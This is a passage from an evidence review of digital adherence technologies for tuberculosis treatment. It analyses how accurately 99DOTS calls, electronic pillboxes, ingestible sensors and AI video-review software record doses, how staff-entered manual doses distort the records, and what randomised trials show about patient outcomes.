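| Software reading photographs of urine tests, Argentina | People reading the same photographs | 81–86% | 91–95% | Not reported | Not reported |

The results for 99DOTS in Tanzania were close to those in India. The Philippine study found a specificity of zero because the only two of its 103 participants with no isoniazid in their urine had both called. With so few people, the confidence interval runs from 0% to 84%, so the true figure could easily be the same as in India.

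The Philippine study also had the highest accuracy of the three, at 92%, even though 99DOTS missed both people who were not taking their pills and all six of its flags were wrong. Assuming that everyone was taking their pills would have been 98% accurate.

Zary and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence for both 99DOTS and pillboxes as very low. Researchers rarely chose participants at random, and people were often missing from the analysis. There were also signs that studies with less favourable results may have gone unpublished. The most dependable finding for 99DOTS is probably that few of its flags were correct, because this appeared in every study and follows from high adherence and moderate sensitivity.

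### Why pillbox results vary so much

For pillboxes, sensitivity ranged from 25% to 100% and specificity from 15% to 100%. Much of this variation comes from differences in how researchers defined adherence, whom they studied and what they compared the box with.

In the Tanzanian pillbox study, the same patients and box openings gave different sensitivity and specificity depending on how adherence was defined. When a patient needed a perfect six-month record to count as adherent, sensitivity was 25% and specificity 69%. When 95% of doses was enough, sensitivity rose to 79% and specificity fell to 15%. Youden's index was about −0.05 under both definitions, so the box agreed with the pill count no better than chance.

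That result is weak evidence about pillboxes in general. By the study's estimate, patients took more than 96% of their doses, so one or two unrecorded openings or miscounted pills could determine which group a person fell into. The original researchers had also used the pillbox as the standard for judging the other measures. Zary and colleagues reversed the comparison, which is mathematically sound but leaves very small groups. Replacing the pill count with a urine test for isoniazid did not improve agreement, perhaps because a urine test covers two days and the box record covered six months.

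*Pilot evaluation of a second-generation electronic pill box for adherence to Bedaquiline* (Bionghi, Daftary and colleagues, 2018) is at the other extreme. It covers 21 hospital inpatients who had both HIV and drug-resistant tuberculosis. Researchers put HIV drugs in the box for the first week, then one tuberculosis drug in each of the next two weeks (levofloxacin and bedaquiline). Nurses gave the patients their other medicines.

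Pill counts showed three missed doses out of 489, and the box had stayed closed for all three, which is where the specificity of 100% comes from. Its confidence interval runs from 29% to 100%. All three were doses of HIV drugs. By the pill count, nobody missed a dose of either tuberculosis drug, so the study provides no evidence of how well the box detects missed tuberculosis treatment. The box also recorded six other doses as missed that the count showed as taken, so only three of its nine flags were right, despite almost perfect sensitivity and specificity. (Bionghi and colleagues use the two terms the other way round, because they count a missed dose as the positive result.)

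The preventive treatment study had a much larger sample, but its participants could more easily produce a near-complete record because they had 12 doses to take rather than 182. They carried the tuberculosis bacteria without being ill and took one dose a week. They counted as adherent according to the box if it recorded at least 11 openings.

Even so, the box's sensitivity varied widely by country. It was 96% in the United States and in Spain but 54% among the 57 participants in South Africa, where the box record wrongly classed as non-adherent 21 of the 46 people whose pill counts showed that they had finished or nearly finished treatment. The threshold and the method of checking were the same at every site, so neither can explain the gap. A programme that relied on the overall figure of 93% would have misjudged many of the South African patients.

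At every site in that study, nobody with more than one dose left over had a near-complete box record (100% specificity). But neither the box nor the pill count can detect pills that people throw away. Pill counts also call for caution because *Effectiveness of Electronic Reminders to Improve Medication Adherence in Tuberculosis Patients* found less poor adherence using counts alone than using counts and box openings together.

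The best result for a pillbox in tuberculosis patients comes from the Chinese study of 319 people, in which the box record and the urine colour agreed 98% of the time. Researchers checked the colour during unannounced home visits and found it missing in about a third of patients, so the high agreement doesn't depend on a handful of cases. It is still surprising, because colour is an unreliable sign of rifampicin, and random errors in the urine check should lower the agreement even when the box record is accurate. The colour may have been much clearer in these patients than in others, or the people judging it may have known what the box had recorded. Until another study repeats the result with a chemical test, it is weak evidence that pillboxes work this well in ordinary use.

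### Why sensor studies report only sensitivity

Both sensor studies, the early test by Belknap and colleagues and the first part of a randomized trial by Browne, Umlauf and colleagues (2019), *Wirelessly observed therapy compared to directly observed therapy*, measured how often the system detected a sensor that staff had watched a patient swallow. The trial used a newer system that paired the sensor with a wearable patch and a mobile device. Sensitivity was at least 95% in both studies. Zary and colleagues rate the certainty of this finding as moderate, a higher rating than they give any other device.

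Staff watched the patients take every dose used in the calculation, so there were no missed doses from which to calculate specificity. Belknap and colleagues recorded three signals that matched no sensor, so the system might record a dose when nobody has swallowed one. Researchers could measure specificity by having patients wear the receiver on days when they took nothing and counting how often the system recorded a dose.

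### Software that judges videos

*Application of Artificial Intelligence to the Monitoring of Medication Adherence* tested software on 497 videos from 51 patients in Uganda. Three people had agreed that 405 of the videos showed a patient taking pills and that the other 92 did not. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, turned each video into a list of numbers. A second program converted the list into a score between 0 and 1, representing the probability that the patient had taken the medicine.

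The best of four networks had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 55%, so it approved almost half of the videos in which nobody took a pill. That result used a cut-off of 0.6, which meant that the software approved any video scoring above it. Raising or lowering the cut-off changed the balance:

| Score needed for approval | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's index | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
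| 0.5 | 97% | 43% | 0.40 | 87% |
| 0.6 | 95% | 54% | 0.49 | 87% |
| 0.7 | 89% | 67% | 0.56 | 85% |

Someone choosing a cut-off by accuracy would avoid 0.7, even though it catches 62 of the 92 videos without pill-taking and a cut-off of 0.5 catches 40. All of these figures may be too favourable, because videos from the same patient could appear in both the training and test data, and the software may partly have learned to recognise particular people or rooms.

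A larger and more recent study avoided this problem by keeping each patient's videos together during development. In *An Artificial Intelligence Supervision Program to Improve Video-Observed Therapy*, Guo, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested their software in Shenzhen, China, on 7,237 new videos from 992 patients. To pass, a video had to show the patient displaying the pills, putting them in the mouth and swallowing. Specialists judged that 5,653 videos met this standard and 1,584 did not.

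Community health workers had already reviewed the same videos in their normal work and had approved every one as showing adherence. Their sensitivity was therefore 100%, their specificity zero and their accuracy 78%. The software had a sensitivity of 88%, a specificity of 73% and an accuracy of 85%. Its Youden's index was 0.61, compared with zero for the health workers.

About 63% of the software's flags were correct, far more than for 99DOTS, partly because failures were more common, with 22% of the videos falling short of the standard. A correct flag is also weaker evidence of a missed dose here, because the specialists judged only what was visible in the video and did no urine tests. In 1,156 of the 1,584 videos that fell short, the patient swallowed something but had not first shown the pills to the camera. Many of these patients may well have taken their medicine.

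The more worrying videos are the 302 in which patients showed their pills but did not visibly put them in their mouths or did not visibly swallow them. Someone who wanted credit for a dose without taking it might record a video like this, and Guo and colleagues built the software partly to detect such deception. It approved 135 of the 302 videos (45%) and rejected the other 55%. Its overall specificity was higher, at 73%, mainly because it did better on the much larger group of patients who had not shown their pills.

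## Why taken doses go unrecorded and missed doses are recorded as taken

A patient who takes a pill but sends no text may only need a working phone or an easier way to report. Easier reporting would only make false reports easier for a patient who sends the text without taking the pill, and that patient needs help with the treatment itself. Much more is known about unreported doses than about false reports.

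Most of the evidence on causes comes from interviews and surveys. Bahukudumbi, Chilala and colleagues, in *Contextual factors influencing implementation of tuberculosis digital adherence technologies*, reviewed 66 reports and counted how many mentioned each obstacle to patients' use of the tools. The main ones were:

| Obstacle | Reports that mention it |
|---|---|
| Stigma | 17 |
| Weak networks or unreliable electricity | 15 |
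| No phone, a shared phone, no credit or no signal | 14 |
| Faults in the device or software | 12 |
| Difficulty reading, or messages in the wrong language | 10 |
| A tool that is too complicated or physically hard to use | 10 |
| Tiredness with the technology | 5 |
| Poor explanation of the tool by health workers | 4 |
| A wish to please health workers, leading to inaccurate data | 1 |

All but the last of these make patients use the tools less, which leaves gaps in the record even if they take every pill. The counts show how often researchers came across a problem, not how many doses it affected. Stigma may also rank first partly because the reviewers included survey findings on stigma and privacy if at least 5% of respondents reported them, but required at least 15% for most other findings.

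False reporting may not be rare even though the last row contains only one report of it, because patients who texted without taking their pills would have to admit the deception to an interviewer. It is easier for patients to say that they took their pills and forgot to text.

### Phones, networks and boxes left at home

Several interview studies accompanied the five-country trials of medication labels and pillboxes. *Acceptability of Digital Adherence Technologies to support people with drug-susceptible TB* (Dube, Mboniswa and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews in South Africa with 35 patients and with 33 health workers and others involved in the programme. Some patients shared a phone with relatives and couldn't text when someone else had it, and others had lost or damaged theirs. The texts were free but went through only if the phone had some credit, a problem nobody managed to fix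 during the trial. Planned power cuts left phones uncharged and weakened the signal.

Some networks in the Philippines also required at least one peso (about two US cents) of phone credit, according to *Digital Adherence Technologies and Differentiated Care for Tuberculosis Treatment* (Leung, Alacapa and colleagues, 2024). One patient there worked in a factory that banned phones.

Faults could also affect a whole clinic. In *Factors related to the utilization of digital adherence technologies in tuberculosis care* (Gonçalves Tasca, Mganga and colleagues, 2024), a Tanzanian nurse describes days when the monitoring software failed and every patient's calendar showed a missed dose. When staff phoned, the patients said they had taken their pills. Their word alone is weak evidence, but a clinic's patients are unlikely to all skip a pill on the same day. Unlike a gap in one record, which could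 have many causes, a gap in every record at once probably comes from the equipment.

Pillboxes work without the patient's phone, but the patient has to have the box at hand. Some South African patients feared that the box would reveal their illness, so when they travelled they took out the pills and left the box behind. If a patient removes three days' pills on a Friday, the record will show one dose taken and two missed. Others opened the box when the alarm rang before work but took the pills later in the day, so their records were wrong if they forgot.

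Travel also causes people to miss pills. In the Indian urine-test cohort, 167 of the 650 patients said they had missed at least one dose during treatment. *Understanding Nonadherence to Tuberculosis Medications in India Using Urine Drug Metabolite Testing* reports that 67 of them (40%) gave travel or being away from home as a reason. So a health worker who hears that a patient has been away can't assume that the patient took the unrecorded doses.

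Whether a digital tool reduces stigma depends on what it replaces. A pillbox or a text message can make the illness less visible than daily clinic visits do, and 14 of the reports in the review found that digital tools reduced stigma. But an alarm or a daily phone call makes the illness more visible than taking pills at home unmonitored. One Indian patient hid from the children in the household to make the calls. By contrast, *Facilitators and barriers to uptake of digital adherence technologies* (Shewamene, Belachew and colleagues, 2024) found that health workers in Ethiopia worried about stigma from the tools but patients who used them did not.

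Some patients didn't know why they should report their doses. One South African man saw no use in texting about a pill he had already taken. Staff were sometimes poorly prepared too. A nurse in the Philippines learned the system by experimenting on his phone, and a midwife began working with it before she had any training.

Envelopes for 99DOTS, which Indian health workers had to wrap around the blister packs themselves, were also in short supply, according to *Explaining Differences in the Acceptability of 99DOTS, a Cell Phone–Based Strategy* (Thomas, Kumar and colleagues, 2020). Without an envelope, a patient has no number to call. *Impact of the 99DOTS digital adherence technology on tuberculosis treatment outcomes* found that only 33% of patients in a North Indian state ever called after the system was introduced. Shortages may help explain this, but it is unclear how many of these patients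 had received envelopes.

### Why patients call less as treatment goes on

In the urine-test study by Thomas and colleagues, 71% of patients in the first two months of treatment had called shortly before the visit, compared with 64% in later months. The share with isoniazid in their urine fell less, from 90% to 87%. If patients with and without the drug had kept calling at their early rates, this drop in pill-taking would have reduced calling by less than one percentage point, so most of the fall reflects a change in calling rather than in pill-taking. Among patients with the drug in their urine, the share who had called fell from 74% to 68%.

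This comparison is limited because the early and late figures describe different people, and a difference in calling this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. The average for the later months also combines periods with different results. About 8% of patients visited in the third and fourth months had no isoniazid in their urine, compared with 16% of those visited later. A patient who stops calling near the end of treatment may well have stopped taking the pills too.

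Calling also declined over the course of treatment in Uganda, according to *Implementation, feasibility, and acceptability of 99DOTS-based supervision of treatment for drug-susceptible TB*. Among 462 patients, the median share of doses confirmed by phone was 58%, with medians of 51% for people with HIV and 64% for people without it. Call records alone can't distinguish missed doses from doses taken without a call.

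The interviews support the idea that people tire of reporting. A 51-year-old South African woman said she took her medicine but didn't text because she "was just tired", and she later switched to a pillbox. An Indian patient described losing interest in calling after the early months. Patients in India received no reward for calling. From their interviews, Thomas and colleagues linked lower acceptance of 99DOTS to a belief that health workers weren't acting on the records.

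### Calls and openings without a pill

The main evidence for false reports comes from the urine tests. Of the 72 patients without isoniazid in their urine, 28 had recently called, and Thomas and colleagues presume they called without taking their pills. Some of the 28 may have been honest, because the test can miss a pill taken almost 48 hours earlier.

A different analysis of the same cohort, by Subbaraman and colleagues, slightly weakens that explanation. Zary and colleagues write that, in this analysis, 20 of the 350 patients who had reported at least two doses by phone in the previous 72 hours had no isoniazid in their urine. If all 350 had taken a pill in the past day, the test should have missed fewer than four of them, because it misses fewer than 1% of people who took a dose that recently. Some of the 20 may have taken their last pill earlier, but some probably called without taking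 one.

The numbers don't show why people called. Sometimes a relative reports the dose. One Indian patient's son made the calls, and family members and neighbours in South Africa helped patients send their texts. A helper may not know whether the patient swallowed the pill. A patient might also push out a pill, make the call and then forget to swallow it.

In the clearest individual case, a South African nurse told Dube and colleagues about a patient whose record showed her opening her box every morning. Her family told the clinic that she opened it when the alarm sounded and took nothing. The account is second-hand and doesn't include the patient's own explanation. She may have wanted to look adherent, or she may have opened the box out of habit or to stop the noise. An Ethiopian patient who had already taken the day's pills opened the box several more times because the alarm kept sounding.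 Those openings did no harm, but they show that an alarm can lead people to open the box for reasons unrelated to taking a pill.

Medication labels may be easier to misuse than 99DOTS. In Ethiopia each code was valid for a week, so a patient who knew it could text it every day without touching the pack. The hidden numbers in 99DOTS are meant to prevent this.

There is good evidence that patients care how their records look. Some Ethiopian patients who received mistaken messages about missed doses feared that staff would consider them non-adherent, and went to the clinic to explain. Some in Tanzania sent several texts a day to make sure one was recorded. In the Philippines, health workers were supposed to visit anyone with two missed days in a row, and Leung and colleagues suggest that patients kept to their treatment partly to avoid a visit that could expose their illness. But a daily text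 would prevent the visit whether or not the patient took the pill.

None of the patients quoted in the South African, Ethiopian, Tanzanian and Philippine studies admits to doing this or describes making a false report for fear of being scolded or put back under direct observation. These motives are plausible, but they are inferred from the patients' situation.

Encouraging patients to report may leave fewer taken doses unrecorded but cause more missed doses to be recorded as taken. Among people in the Indian study who had no isoniazid in their urine, 52% of those in the first two months had called, compared with 34% later. The difference is uncertain because the early group included only about 20 people, but pill-takers also called more in those months. If a campaign persuaded both people who took their pills and people who didn't to call more, health workers would have fewer false flags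 to follow up but would miss more of the people who need help.

False records of taken doses are also hard to discover because staff have no reason to investigate them. A nurse in the Philippines said that patients who seemed compliant received less supervision. The South African nurse learned of her patient's missed pills only because the family told her.

### Patients with no data

Sometimes researchers get no usable record. Kuhlin, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment Adherence With an Oral 9-Month Regimen for Rifampicin-Resistant Tuberculosis*, followed 248 patients in South Africa. Staff observed doses in hospital, and pillboxes recorded openings at home. Researchers had to download the data directly from each box, and for 39 patients (16%) they obtained no usable pillbox data. They couldn't contact 21 of these patients, nine had forgotten the box, and six had lost it. Data for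 the other three were missing for other reasons.

| | Usable data (209 patients) | No usable pillbox data (39 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| HIV-positive | 67% | 85% |
| Average haemoglobin at the start | 10.8 g/dL | 9.0 g/dL |
| Lost to follow-up | 24% | 62% |
| Treatment succeeded | 56% | 21% |
| Died | 13% | 13% |

The patients without data were more anaemic and had less albumin, a blood protein that tends to fall in severe illness. But the same share died in both groups, and a similar share had bacteria visible in their sputum at the start. The largest difference was that most of the patients without data dropped out of care.

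Leaving these 39 people out makes the results look better. Treatment succeeded in 56% of the patients with usable data but in only 51% of all 248. Leaving them out probably makes adherence look better too, although nobody can measure adherence in people who have no data. Suppose the 209 patients with data took 80% of their doses on average and the other 39 took 40%. An analysis of the 209 would give 80%, but the average for everyone would be 74%.

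Kuhlin and colleagues assumed that missing data was unrelated to adherence. But they acknowledge that most of the 39 patients with missing data were lost to follow-up, which was associated with lower adherence among the patients they could measure. They used repeated contact attempts and home visits to recover data for 50 of the 74 patients lost to follow-up. A busy clinic would probably recover fewer.

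Counting every day without data as a missed dose would cause the opposite error, because a patient who forgot to bring the box may have taken every pill. Missing data should therefore have their own category. They are also a reason to contact the patient, since many of the people without data in this study dropped out of treatment.

The interview studies have a similar gap. Gonçalves Tasca and colleagues did not interview patients who had stopped using the tools, and in the Philippines two people who had chosen not to use them declined to be interviewed. Dube and colleagues did interview three people who had opted out, one of whom had returned his box because the alarm had started ringing half an hour early or late.

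### When staff stop acting on flags

Of the 27 reports in the review that covered health workers, seven mentioned inaccurate records as an obstacle. Bahukudumbi and colleagues write that some staff responded by contacting large numbers of patients to check whether they had taken their pills. Others began to assume that patients who didn't report were taking their pills anyway, and contacted fewer of them. One health worker in India said that at most half of patients called, but that they would still take their tablets.

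Patients who stop calling are usually still taking their pills. In the study by Thomas and colleagues, 157 of the 201 patients who had stopped calling had isoniazid in their urine. A health worker who phoned five of the 201 at random would have a 29% chance of reaching only people who had recently taken their pills. After a few such rounds, the health worker could easily conclude that the flags mean nothing, but ignoring them would mean missing all 44 patients who had no isoniazid in their urine.

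Ignoring flags may also make the records worse. Patients who think nobody acts on their calls have less reason to make them, and each patient who stops calling while still taking the pills adds another false flag. If the share of pill-takers who called in this study had fallen from 70% to 50%, false flags would have risen from 157 to about 262. The two halves of this cycle appear separately in the interviews, so the cycle as a whole is an inference.

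Some staff still had confidence in the records. Health workers interviewed by Thomas and colleagues generally accepted 99DOTS and found its alerts useful. Many health workers in Tanzania said digital monitoring helped them concentrate on patients with gaps.

Patients also learned to ignore false alarms. In the Philippines, most who received a reminder after reporting a dose disregarded it because they were sure they had taken their pills. One woman in her forties was less certain and said such messages made her "think again".

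## What happens when staff fill in the missing doses

A health worker who follows up on a missing dose can also enter it manually, and it then counts as taken. With 99DOTS in India, as in the five-country trials, staff are supposed to contact a patient whose signal is missing and enter a manual dose if the patient says they took the pill. A manual dose is therefore usually based on what a patient tells someone responsible for their care.

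The accuracy figures given so far for 99DOTS are based only on patients' own calls. According to Subbaraman and colleagues, clinics in routine care normally use a record that also includes doses staff entered manually.

### Cleared flags in India

Thomas and colleagues compared both versions of the record with urine tests from the same 597 patients. The table uses the counts from Zary and colleagues.

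| | Patients' own calls | Calls and manual doses |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 201 | 107 |
| Flagged patients with no isoniazid in their urine | 44 | 28 |
| Flags that are right | 22% | 26% |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 85% |
| Specificity | 61% | 39% |
| Accuracy | 69% | 79% |
| Patients recorded as adherent | 66% | 82% |

Doses that staff entered manually removed the flags from 94 patients, of whom 78 had isoniazid in their urine and 16 did not. Staff had therefore cleared about half of the 157 flagged patients who had recently taken a pill, but also more than a third of the 44 who had not. If they had picked 94 flagged patients at random, they would have cleared about 73 who had taken a pill and 21 who had not, so phoning patients improved on a random choice by only about five patients.

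The difference between the two clearance rates (50% and 36%) could be due to chance. Subbaraman and colleagues, who flagged anyone with no call on at least two of three days, found a clearer difference. Staff cleared 72% of the flagged patients who had isoniazid in their urine and 53% of those who did not. So a manual dose is probably some evidence that the patient took a pill, but it is weak.

Patients without isoniazid were about twice as likely as pill-takers to have a flag in the first place. To preserve the record's ability to tell the two groups apart, staff would have had to clear pill-takers at about twice the rate of the other patients, but they cleared them at only 1.4 times the rate. Youden's index, which measures that ability, fell from 0.31 to 0.24.

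### How the average improved

Adherence was 88% according to the urine tests and 66% according to patients' calls alone. Adding the doses that staff recorded manually raised the second figure to 82%, so a programme manager who looked only at the total would conclude that the record had become much more accurate.

Part of that improvement came from new mistakes, because in a total, a patient wrongly recorded as adherent cancels out one wrongly recorded as non-adherent. Of the 94 patients whose changed status moved the total towards the truth, 16 had correct records that became wrong. If staff had also cleared the 28 remaining flagged patients who had no isoniazid in their urine, the record would have shown 87% adherence, within about a percentage point of the urine tests, but it would have identified none of the 72 people who needed help.

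Accuracy also rose, from 69% to 79%, because most of the patients it counts were taking their pills. A programme that tracked accuracy and average adherence would have seen both improve while the number of non-adherent patients it could find fell from 44 to 28.

### What patients say on the phone

Thomas and colleagues suggest that patients hesitate to admit missed doses when a health worker calls. This is plausible because most people who tested negative for isoniazid also told researchers they had missed no doses in the past four days. Zary and colleagues point out that health workers may want to report good results, which could also explain some of the manually entered doses. The Indian data don't show whether staff spoke to every patient whose dose they entered.

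More thorough phoning would not necessarily help. Suppose staff had reached all 201 flagged patients, and the patients had answered as truthfully as they did when researchers asked about the past four days. Staff would have marked the dose as taken for about 152 of the 157 people who had taken a pill and 34 of the 44 who had not. The record would have shown 97% adherence. Only about 15 flags would have remained, and they would have correctly identified about 10 of the 72 people without isoniazid.

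The procedure also requires staff to ask about recent doses, because they have to fill in particular days. A health worker could also ask when the patient last missed a dose, a question that identified more of the people without isoniazid during the home visits. The answer wouldn't show whether the patient took yesterday's pill, but it might show that the patient needs support.

### Manual doses in five countries

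Alacapa and colleagues analysed 1.38 million days on which 9,511 patients were due to take a dose. The monitoring system received a text message or box-opening signal on 84% of those days. Staff manually recorded a dose as taken on 11%, confirmed a missed dose on 0.3%, and left 4% with no information. They marked 39 doses as taken for every one they marked as missed.

Without urine tests, nobody can tell how many of the manual doses patients actually took. The ratio looks too good given that 22% of the flagged patients in India had no isoniazid in their urine, but that figure counts people rather than days and comes from a different device. Staff also had little reason to mark a dose as missed, because the calendar already showed the gap and changing its colour took extra work. *Process Evaluation of Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Trials of Digital Adherence Technologies* (Madden, Tadesse and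 colleagues, 2025) quotes a Ukrainian health worker who asked why a dose that the program had already recorded as missed had "to be colored (verified) again". Some doses that patients admitted missing may therefore be among the 4% with no information.

Manual doses also hid a large difference between the devices. Patients with labels sent a text on 76% of days, while those with pillboxes opened the box on 87%. Staff entered more doses for label users, and counting all manual doses raised the figure to 95% or 96% for both devices. Someone comparing the combined records would conclude that labels and pillboxes worked equally well.

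Staff entered only 10% of the manual doses on the day of the dose, and entered 42% of them more than a week later. For pillbox users, staff entered a quarter of manual doses at least three weeks late. Few people can remember whether they took a pill on a particular day three weeks ago, so an entry this late is probably a judgement about how the patient has been doing in general. It also comes too late to be much help to a patient who had stopped taking the pills.

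Delays were longest in the Philippines, where staff entered more than half of manual doses over a week late. For nearly a third of label users there, staff were over a week late in resolving at least one gap of more than seven days without a text, or never resolved it. Alacapa and colleagues note that some tuberculosis staff had moved to COVID-19 vaccination. Some entries may also have been late because staff tried and failed to reach patients, which can't be distinguished from neglect in the records.

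Staff who checked the records more often did not always enter doses promptly. Madden and colleagues found that someone at the average facility logged in on 42% of weekdays in the Philippines and 76% in Ukraine. Yet Ukrainian staff also entered about half of their manual doses more than a week late. The Russian invasion and cuts in tuberculosis staff had made it harder to contact patients.

Alacapa and colleagues warn that staff in busy clinics may be tempted to fill in the calendar without clear confirmation from the patient. Critics have long had the same worry about the paper calendars in tuberculosis registers.

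### Near-perfect records in Uganda

Counting the doses that staff entered manually made the largest difference in a Ugandan trial of 99DOTS. Patients' own calls covered a median of 58% of their doses, and including the manual doses raised the median to 99%, according to *Implementation, feasibility, and acceptability of 99DOTS-based supervision of treatment for drug-susceptible TB*, a companion study to the trial.

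The median share of doses that patients called in fell from 71% in the first month to 46% in the sixth, but staff filled in more of the missing doses, and the combined figure rose from 96% to 100%. Over the whole course, a quarter of patients called in fewer than 39% of their doses and another quarter called in more than 75%. In the combined record, three quarters of patients had at least 96%, so it was hard to tell who was doing well and who was in difficulty.

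It is unclear what many of the Ugandan entries were based on. Of the 462 patients, 409 at least once went more than three doses in a row without calling, and staff logged a phone call, home visit or extra clinic visit for 261 of them. Staff logged 1,356 such contacts in all, but manual doses made up about 40% of all expected doses, or roughly 30,000, which is more than 20 for each logged contact. This doesn't show that staff invented doses, because they may not have logged every call and they also saw patients at refill visits every two to four weeks. Of 22 health workers surveyed, 20 said they counted leftover pills at refills, so some manual doses may have been based on more than the patient's word.

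The companion study treats the manual doses as confirmation that patients took more than 98% of their pills, and cites the 88% adherence in India as similar evidence. But anyone who has taken a single recent dose passes the urine test used in India, and one patient in eight still failed it, which fits poorly with a record close to 100%. *Digital adherence technology for tuberculosis treatment supervision* (Cattamanchi, Crowder and colleagues, 2021), the main report of the trial, lists the inability to verify doses among its limitations.

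Doses that staff enter manually can also change the apparent trend in adherence. De Groot, Straetemans and colleagues pooled data from 11 projects in ten countries (*Time Trend Analysis of Tuberculosis Treatment While Using Digital Adherence Technologies*, 2022) and found that staff had entered about 22% of the doses recorded as taken. Among patients with drug-susceptible disease, recorded adherence rose between the first and second months and then declined. Without the manual doses, the early rise disappeared and adherence fell from the start.

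They had suggested that the rise came from patients getting used to the technology. If so, it should have appeared in the patients' own signals. It didn't, so it more likely came from staff filling in more gaps. For 181 of the 4,988 patients, health workers had entered every recorded dose, so leaving out manual doses left none. This was true of 65 of the 473 patients in projects on drug-resistant disease, or about one in seven.

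### Why staff need to be able to correct the record

Most of the gaps in India were false alarms, and a programme that banned staff from entering doses manually would leave all of those false alarms in its records. Staff entries corrected the records of 78 patients who had taken their pills and almost halved the number of people left to follow up, which matters for a clinic that can make only a few home visits a week.

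Some faults can be fixed only by letting staff correct the record. If a text message is lost and staff can't correct the record, the patient will still look non-adherent, even when a health worker believes the patient's explanation.

The phone call can also be worthwhile in itself. *Explaining Differences in the Acceptability of 99DOTS* links patients' acceptance of the system partly to a sense that more phone contact had improved their relationship with health workers. But health workers in the five-country trials told interviewers they believed some patients used the devices without taking their medicine to avoid being contacted. One in Ukraine described patients opening the box so that the doctor would stop calling. If this is common, frequent calls about gaps may lead to some false signals from the devices as well as false manual doses.

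### Keeping signals and corrections apart

The harm comes mainly from counting a dose that staff entered manually as if the patient had called. Splitting the Indian patients into three groups shows how much information this loses.

| What the record held for the days before the visit | Patients | No isoniazid in urine |
|---|---|---|
| A call from the patient | 396 | 28 (7%) |
| No call, but a manual dose | 94 | 16 (17%) |
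| Neither | 107 | 28 (26%) |

Patients with only a manual dose were more than twice as likely as callers to have no isoniazid in their urine. The pattern was similar under the rule used by Subbaraman and colleagues. Isoniazid was absent in 6% of patients whose own calls kept them off the list, 14% of those whom staff cleared, and 27% of those who were still flagged. The combined record puts callers and cleared patients in the same category.

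If the system stores the signal and the correction separately, staff can enter a manual dose to explain a gap without cancelling the flag. A clinic could then visit the 107 patients with neither a call nor a manual dose first, and the 94 whom staff had cleared second. Visiting only the first group would find 28 of the people without isoniazid. Visiting both would find 44 but take almost twice as many visits. Separate storage doesn't remove this trade-off, but it lets the clinic decide whether to visit the second group.

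Some systems already do much of this. The calendar in the five-country trials showed signals and manual doses in different colours, and the software kept the date of each entry, which let Alacapa and colleagues measure the delays. In some other projects, which kept less detail, De Groot and colleagues could not tell how many of the recorded doses were manual. Storing the reason for each manual entry would also help, because a pill count and a patient's word over the phone are different kinds of evidence.

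Even the five-country system lost useful information when late data from a pillbox overwrote manual doses. The pillbox data were better evidence than the patient's word, but keeping both would have given staff an easy way to test the manual doses. They could have checked how often the box had been opened on days when a patient reported taking the pill.

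## What programmes did with the records and whether patients fared better

Differentiated care means giving more support to patients whose records show more missed doses. Randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients have tested whether it works when digital tools supply the records. In most of them, patients fared no better than under usual care, but trials in Kenya and Tibet found large benefits.

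### Fewer missed doses but no better outcomes in China

Liu and colleagues analysed 2,686 patients in four Chinese prefectures. They randomised whole counties and districts rather than individuals, because doctors who learned a new routine might have used it with all their patients. Every patient kept their pills in the same type of electronic box. In the intervention counties, the box sounded a reminder each morning, and doctors checked the past month's record of box openings when patients came to the clinic. In the control counties, the box gave no reminders and doctors could not see the data.

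In the intervention counties, if a patient had left the box unopened on 20% to 50% of days in a month, the village doctor was supposed to visit every week and the township doctor every two weeks. Liu and colleagues call this intensive management. After a second such month, or a single month with more than half the days missed, the patient was supposed to switch to directly observed therapy.

According to the box records, patients missed 27% of their doses in the control group and 11% in the intervention group. Yet 16% of each group had a poor outcome, which meant death, loss to follow-up (usually an interruption in treatment of at least two months), treatment failure, a switch to treatment for drug-resistant disease, or a recurrence within 18 months of starting treatment. The adjusted risk ratio was 1.01, which is almost no difference, but the 95% confidence interval of 0.73 to 1.40 is compatible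 with anything from a 27% reduction in risk to a 40% increase.

The trial also recorded what happened after the box showed a problem:

| Step | Patients in the intervention group |
|---|---|
| Included in the analysis of adherence | 1,261 |
| Record called for intensive management | 196 (16%) |
| Staff reported providing it | 156 of the 190 with information (82%) |
| Record called for directly observed therapy | 100 (8%) |
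| Staff reported providing it | 53 of the 99 with information (54%) |

The 82% figure is less impressive given how few visits patients received. Under the rules, a patient on intensive management should have received about six visits a month from the two doctors combined. Patients in the intervention group averaged 2.2 visits a month before any change in their care, and those who moved to intensive management then averaged 1.8. For many of them, the change seems to have been recorded but not carried out. Public health staff visited every intervention area each month to check that doctors were following the procedure, but this did not solve the problem.

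*Do electronic medication monitors improve tuberculosis treatment outcomes?* (Wang, Shewade and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier study in China that found the same weakness. A quarter of the adherence data was missing from the information system, and staff seldom moved patients to observed therapy in response to a poor record.

Monthly reviews were also badly suited to the most common poor outcome, loss to follow-up during treatment, which made up 62% of the poor outcomes in the trial by Liu and colleagues. Doctors saw the box record only when a patient came to the clinic, so they had no new data on someone who had stopped coming. Even a patient who did return might already have gone weeks without pills.

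### Why the extra doses may not have mattered

The weak response explains why the record did little for the patients it flagged, but not why outcomes stayed the same when the intervention group as a whole seemed to be taking many more pills. The daily reminder could have improved pill-taking without any help from doctors, and if the extra pills mattered, there should still have been fewer treatment failures and recurrences.

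Liu and colleagues suggest that patients in the control group may have taken enough pills to be cured despite the doses they missed. Recurrence was rare, at 1.9% in the year after successful treatment, which is a third to a half of the rate in the trials that Imperial and colleagues pooled. But in those trials, patients who missed even a tenth of their doses had a much higher risk, and the Chinese control group apparently missed more than a quarter. In both Chinese groups, patients with worse records had worse outcomes. Other differences between these patients might explain that pattern, but it doesn't suggest that missed doses were harmless.

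The trial may also have missed some recurrences, because patients gave sputum samples only twice after treatment and the laboratories used a less sensitive method of growing the bacteria. Missed recurrences would make a real benefit harder to detect, but the trial recorded more recurrences in the intervention group (28) than in the control group (14). These numbers are small enough that chance could explain the difference.

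Another possibility is that the two groups took similar numbers of pills but used the box differently. Patients in the intervention group heard an alarm and knew that a doctor would look at the record. Control patients had less reason to open the box every day and could take out several days' pills at once. Suppose both groups took 89% of their doses, and the intervention group opened the box for each one. The control group's record would show 27% of doses missed if, on 18% of the days when they took a pill, those patients didn't open the box, which would happen if they took out two days' pills together about once a week.

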